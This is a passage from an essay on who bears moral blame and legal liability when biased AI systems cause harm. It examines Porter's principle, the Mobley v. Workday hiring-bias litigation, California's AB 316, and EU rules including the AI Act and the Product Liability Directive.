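The principals are also to blame if they were negligent, failed to take account of moral values such as whether the risk was fairly distributed, or lacked a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

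In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car injures a child because its sensors don't distinguish the child's dark skin from the shadows of trees on the road. The car would have detected a light-skinned child sooner and had more time to stop. Porter calls this a double harm, an injury and an injustice. Engineers who measured only the average detection rate would fail the test, because they ignored how the risk was distributed. So would a regulator who approved the car without asking whether it detected some people less reliably than others. The owner could reasonably rely on the regulator to have asked.

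The last part of Porter's test is very demanding. Suppose two owners send identical cars down the same street, one to fetch medicine and the other to show off a new toy, and each car injures a child because of the same hidden fault. Under this test, the second owner could be to blame for the injury while the first is not, even if neither was careless. This seems too harsh, because the purpose of the trip had nothing to do with the fault. Porter argues that a machine exposes people to an unusual kind of risk, since it may do surprising things nobody can control. But if self-driving cars were safer than ordinary ones, it would be odd to demand a better reason for using them.

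Porter's principle is better than the formula at identifying who should answer for a harm. It leaves out the student, who played no part in the decision to use the system, and the patients whose records trained it. It also partly avoids Thoma's objection, because each principal has to justify only their own part in the decision. An owner asked why the car took a gamble can point out that the engineers chose its attitude to risk, and then explain why it was reasonable to use the car anyway.

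However, Porter discusses only machines that act directly, and sets aside systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. The argument therefore does not cover most uses of the hospital score, or Mrs Smith's care summary. It could probably be extended to a social worker who has no time to check a summary, since the tool has in effect taken over part of the job. It is harder to apply to a doctor who reads a score, examines the patient and makes up her own mind.

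The principle also doesn't give each principal a percentage. Porter says only that a principal may be to blame to some degree and not exclusively. This is reasonable for blame, which has no fixed total, but a victim who needs compensation has to know whom to ask for it. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that automated cars often come from complex networks of organisations with no clear hierarchy, which makes it difficult to settle in advance who is in charge. Hiring tools can be just as complicated. One company may supply the language model, another the training data and a third the finished product. These companies can agree in their contracts how to divide the cost of any harm, but a rejected applicant has not signed the contracts and will probably never see them.

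## How the law divides liability

The law decides which of the companies behind a biased system a rejected applicant can sue, whatever those companies agree in their contracts. A court can often settle this without deciding who deserves blame, because legislatures can make people liable even if they did nothing wrong. For example, if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the driver's employer usually has to pay, even if it trained the driver well and had no warning. This rule makes the cyclist more likely to be compensated and gives employers a reason to supervise their drivers.

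### Intended and unintended discrimination

American employment law has two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as refusing to hire women for warehouse work. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral. If a warehouse requires every applicant to lift 50 kilograms, it will turn away far more women than men, and the employer may be liable even if no manager meant to exclude women. The employer can defend the test by showing that the job requires it, but that will be difficult if the heaviest box weighs 15 kilograms.

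Biased AI systems usually lead to disparate impact claims, because their developers rarely intend the bias. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), someone claiming disparate impact has to show a significant unequal effect on a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. A disparate treatment claim requires evidence of intent, and the employer's knowledge of the unequal effect isn't enough.

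Legal and moral judgments can therefore differ in both directions. A careful company can be liable for a disparate impact it didn't expect. If a company discovers that its hiring screen is unfair to women but keeps selling it to avoid the cost of a fix, it is plainly to blame, but it may not have committed disparate treatment.

### The case against Workday

The best-known American lawsuit about biased hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023 in federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working as a contractor in a role with the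 same requirements. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley alleges that the tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from his CV, which listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He also alleges that personality tests put people with depression at a disadvantage. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has yet decided who is right. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

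Workday's main argument for dismissal was that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday's tools.

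Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin tested this argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so they are not liable for disparate treatment. If the vendor doesn't count as an employer, nobody is liable for it. This resembles a responsibility gap, but the vendor is clearly to blame, and the gap would come from a narrow definition of "employer" rather than from machine learning.

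Judge Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, an appeals court held a company that ran a pension scheme liable as the employer's agent for using life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men. Under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Judge Lin wrote that distinguishing software from people in this way "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

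Most software vendors are still not liable as agents of the employers who use their products. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The test may be harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. An employer who asks one to put CVs in alphabetical order is using it like a spreadsheet, but an employer who asks it to pick the best five has delegated part of the decision. It is less clear that the employer has delegated anything to the model's developer, which may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring.

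The disparate-impact claims also survived. Judge Lin reasoned that Workday was the common factor in all of Mobley's applications, so his 100 rejections were like one employer rejecting 100 similar applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended this result.

A hundred rejections are enough to begin a case but would be weak proof at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. People's real chances vary,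 so the true share is probably higher, and people with the longest runs of rejections have the most reason to sue. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare large numbers of applicants.

### Suing as a group

Few applicants could afford to make that comparison alone. In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action, which lets people with similar claims choose to join one lawsuit. The district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers only the age claim. To join, a person must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

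Workday objected that it makes no recommendations. Judge Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A low score could count as a refusal to recommend someone. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Judge Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

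The order also deals with the difficulty of identifying who lost a job because of bias. Judge Lin held that applicants seeking a court order to stop a discriminatory practice don't have to show that they would have been hired. Their injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms, which everyone the system scored unfairly has suffered. But an applicant's qualifications may affect whether they can claim damages, so the court could decide first whether the system discriminates and whether to stop it, and consider individual payments later.

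Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this kind of approval is low. Judge Lin can reverse the approval once both sides have gathered evidence.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law did not cover applicants because Congress had tried and failed to extend it to them, but the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reported. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday has cited decisions by two appeals courts elsewhere in the country that support its position, so a higher court may eventually disagree with her.

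In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold data from its internal bias tests from the plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The ruling means that a developer, usually the party best able to detect bias, can run tests through its lawyers and keep the data from the people suing it. It doesn't show that Workday's tests found anything wrong.

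The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Several plaintiffs live outside the state, so Workday argued the Act didn't cover them. Judge Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under the Act only if its customers were. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the Act regulates.

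Judge Lin also let Jill Hughes, whose claim concerns asthma and a history of cancer, proceed under federal disability law. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can use medical leave, or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxy variables for illness. If that is true of Workday's tools, they could discriminate against sick people without data on their diagnoses. The judge dismissed two other added claims, one about Asian American applicants and one about Workday's own recruitment, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

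### Workday's defence

Workday says the claims are false. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race, age or disability. Proxy variables could still produce a disparate impact. But if the qualifications are relevant to the job, an unequal result may be lawful.

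In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In its court papers, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It makes several more specific points:

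- Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
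- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The second and third points could be serious problems for the plaintiffs, who have to show both a disparity and its cause. The last point matters because a feature that an employer had switched off can't have caused a rejection there. But that point is much weaker evidence that the features made no difference where they were on. If a biased feature cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, they would lose a quarter of their offers. The share of applications that failed would rise only from 92% to 94%, though, so nearly everyone would still report rejection or silence.

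Workday argues that employers make the decisions, which is partly a question of fact. If recruiters often ignore the scores, the software may have had little effect. But people may follow biased advice even when they are free to reject it, so formal control doesn't settle the question. These are one side's arguments, not findings. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027.

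### Legal agents and moral proxies

In law, unlike in moral philosophy, an agent is a party that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. In *Mobley*, the employers are the principals and Workday is allegedly their agent. The software is not a defendant. In Thoma's terms, it would be the moral proxy, acting for either the employer (a low-level agent) or Workday (a high-level agent).

Employers can't escape liability by delegating their hiring, and a vendor that takes on the task can be liable separately. Mobley sued only Workday, but the employers may be liable too. This division of liability is close to Porter's view that everyone who delegates a task to a machine has to answer for the result.

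Legal agency depends on which task the employer handed over, while the moral proxy problem also concerns whose values the machine should follow. Suppose an employer wants to hire fairly and buys screening software that turns out to be biased against older people. The software is a poor proxy for the employer because it does something the employer would reject. Its vendor may still be the employer's legal agent, which would allow the applicants to sue the vendor.

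The law also holds individual users less responsible than the public sometimes does. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal employment discrimination laws or the age discrimination law. It reasoned that an employer who has to pay will quickly correct its staff. An applicant may therefore blame a recruiter who follows a biased score, but can't sue the recruiter under those laws. Judge Lin thought this reasoning didn't protect Workday, because Workday is not an employee with limited resources and its customers allegedly don't control the company closely.

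### Blaming the machine in court

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one defence against liability for harm involving AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* text.

The law is mainly a precaution, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, holding that the airline was responsible for everything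 on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the law might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault.

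Those exceptions preserve much of the argument about responsibility gaps. AB 316 stops a developer from saying "the AI did it", but in a negligence case the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If the developer in the case of the deaf women had been in California, it could have pointed to its careful tests. Under the exception for other people's fault, a company could also shift some of the blame to its customers or to the victim, who was sometimes blamed in Nguyen and colleagues' mock trials.

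Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. A law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Other American rules

California's Civil Rights Council has also written regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that the state's discrimination law applies when employers use software to make hiring decisions or help people make them. They define an agent to include anyone who uses such software to perform a function traditionally performed by the employer, as Workday allegedly does. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Courts can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives companies a reason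 to test, but a company that finds bias and does nothing will have a weaker defense.

Colorado tried to impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI, as originally passed, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to inform deployers of known risks, and deployers had to assess each system's impact and tell people when it contributed to an important decision about them. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not have used it to claim compensation. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, while businesses and consumer groups kept arguing over whether to rewrite the law.

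New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools before employers use them. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. That might worry a small firm, but it is a small amount for a large firm that saves millions of dollars by automating recruitment.

The federal government, by contrast, has pulled back from enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims. But they have to find the evidence and the money without much help from the government, and few know that an AI system has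 scored them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system for professional purposes. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

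Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This division roughly matches Thoma's distinction between high-level and low-level agents, but a company can move from one role to the other. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

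Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Breaking these rules can lead to large fines, but these go to public authorities, and the Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. A rejected applicant would normally rely on equality law instead. EU law prohibits both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. In employment cases, the applicant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. The employer then has to prove that none occurred, which helps applicants who can't inspect the system.

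The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. The new version applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely.

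Discrimination alone does not count as damage under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a diagnostic program is worse at recognising heart attacks in women, a woman who suffers lasting injury because it missed hers may have a claim against the manufacturer. But if a woman is rejected for a job because a hiring screen marks women down, she has no claim under the directive unless she also suffers one of the listed harms. Otherwise, she must use equality law.

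Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can limit this defence. This is stricter on manufacturers than a test of carelessness. If a council in the EU used the tool from the case of the deaf women, and one of them broke her hip in a fall because she had too little care, the developer could not avoid liability just by showing that its tests were reasonable. Testing the tool on enough notes from deaf people could have revealed the problem. The woman would still have to show that the tool was defective and that its summary led to her fall.

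The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The directive could have covered discrimination where national law allowed compensation for it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend mainly on each country's own law.

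### Who can be made to pay

The table summarises the main routes to payment but leaves out many exceptions. The second row depends on a theory that Judge Lin accepted in *Mobley*, where no appeals court has yet reviewed it.

| Who pays | For what | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Employer in the US | Discrimination in its hiring, including lost pay | Intent, or a practice with a significant unequal effect. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job. |
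| Hiring-software vendor in the US | The same, as the employer's agent | The same, and that the employer delegated a traditional hiring function to it |
| Developer or user of AI in California | Harm under existing law, such as negligence | Whatever that law requires. The defendant can't argue that the AI acted autonomously. |
| Employer in the EU | Direct or indirect discrimination | Facts that suggest discrimination, after which the employer must disprove it |
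| Software manufacturer in the EU | Injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not discrimination alone | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness |
| Provider or deployer under the EU AI Act | Fines, which do not go to the victim | A breach of its duties under the Act |

Data contributors barely appear in these rules. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege that Workday's tools learn from information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes, but they are not suing those staff. Someone who deliberately corrupts a system's training data could be liable under other laws, such as those against computer misuse. But a person whose ordinary records or writing helped make a system biased will almost never be liable for the harm it does.
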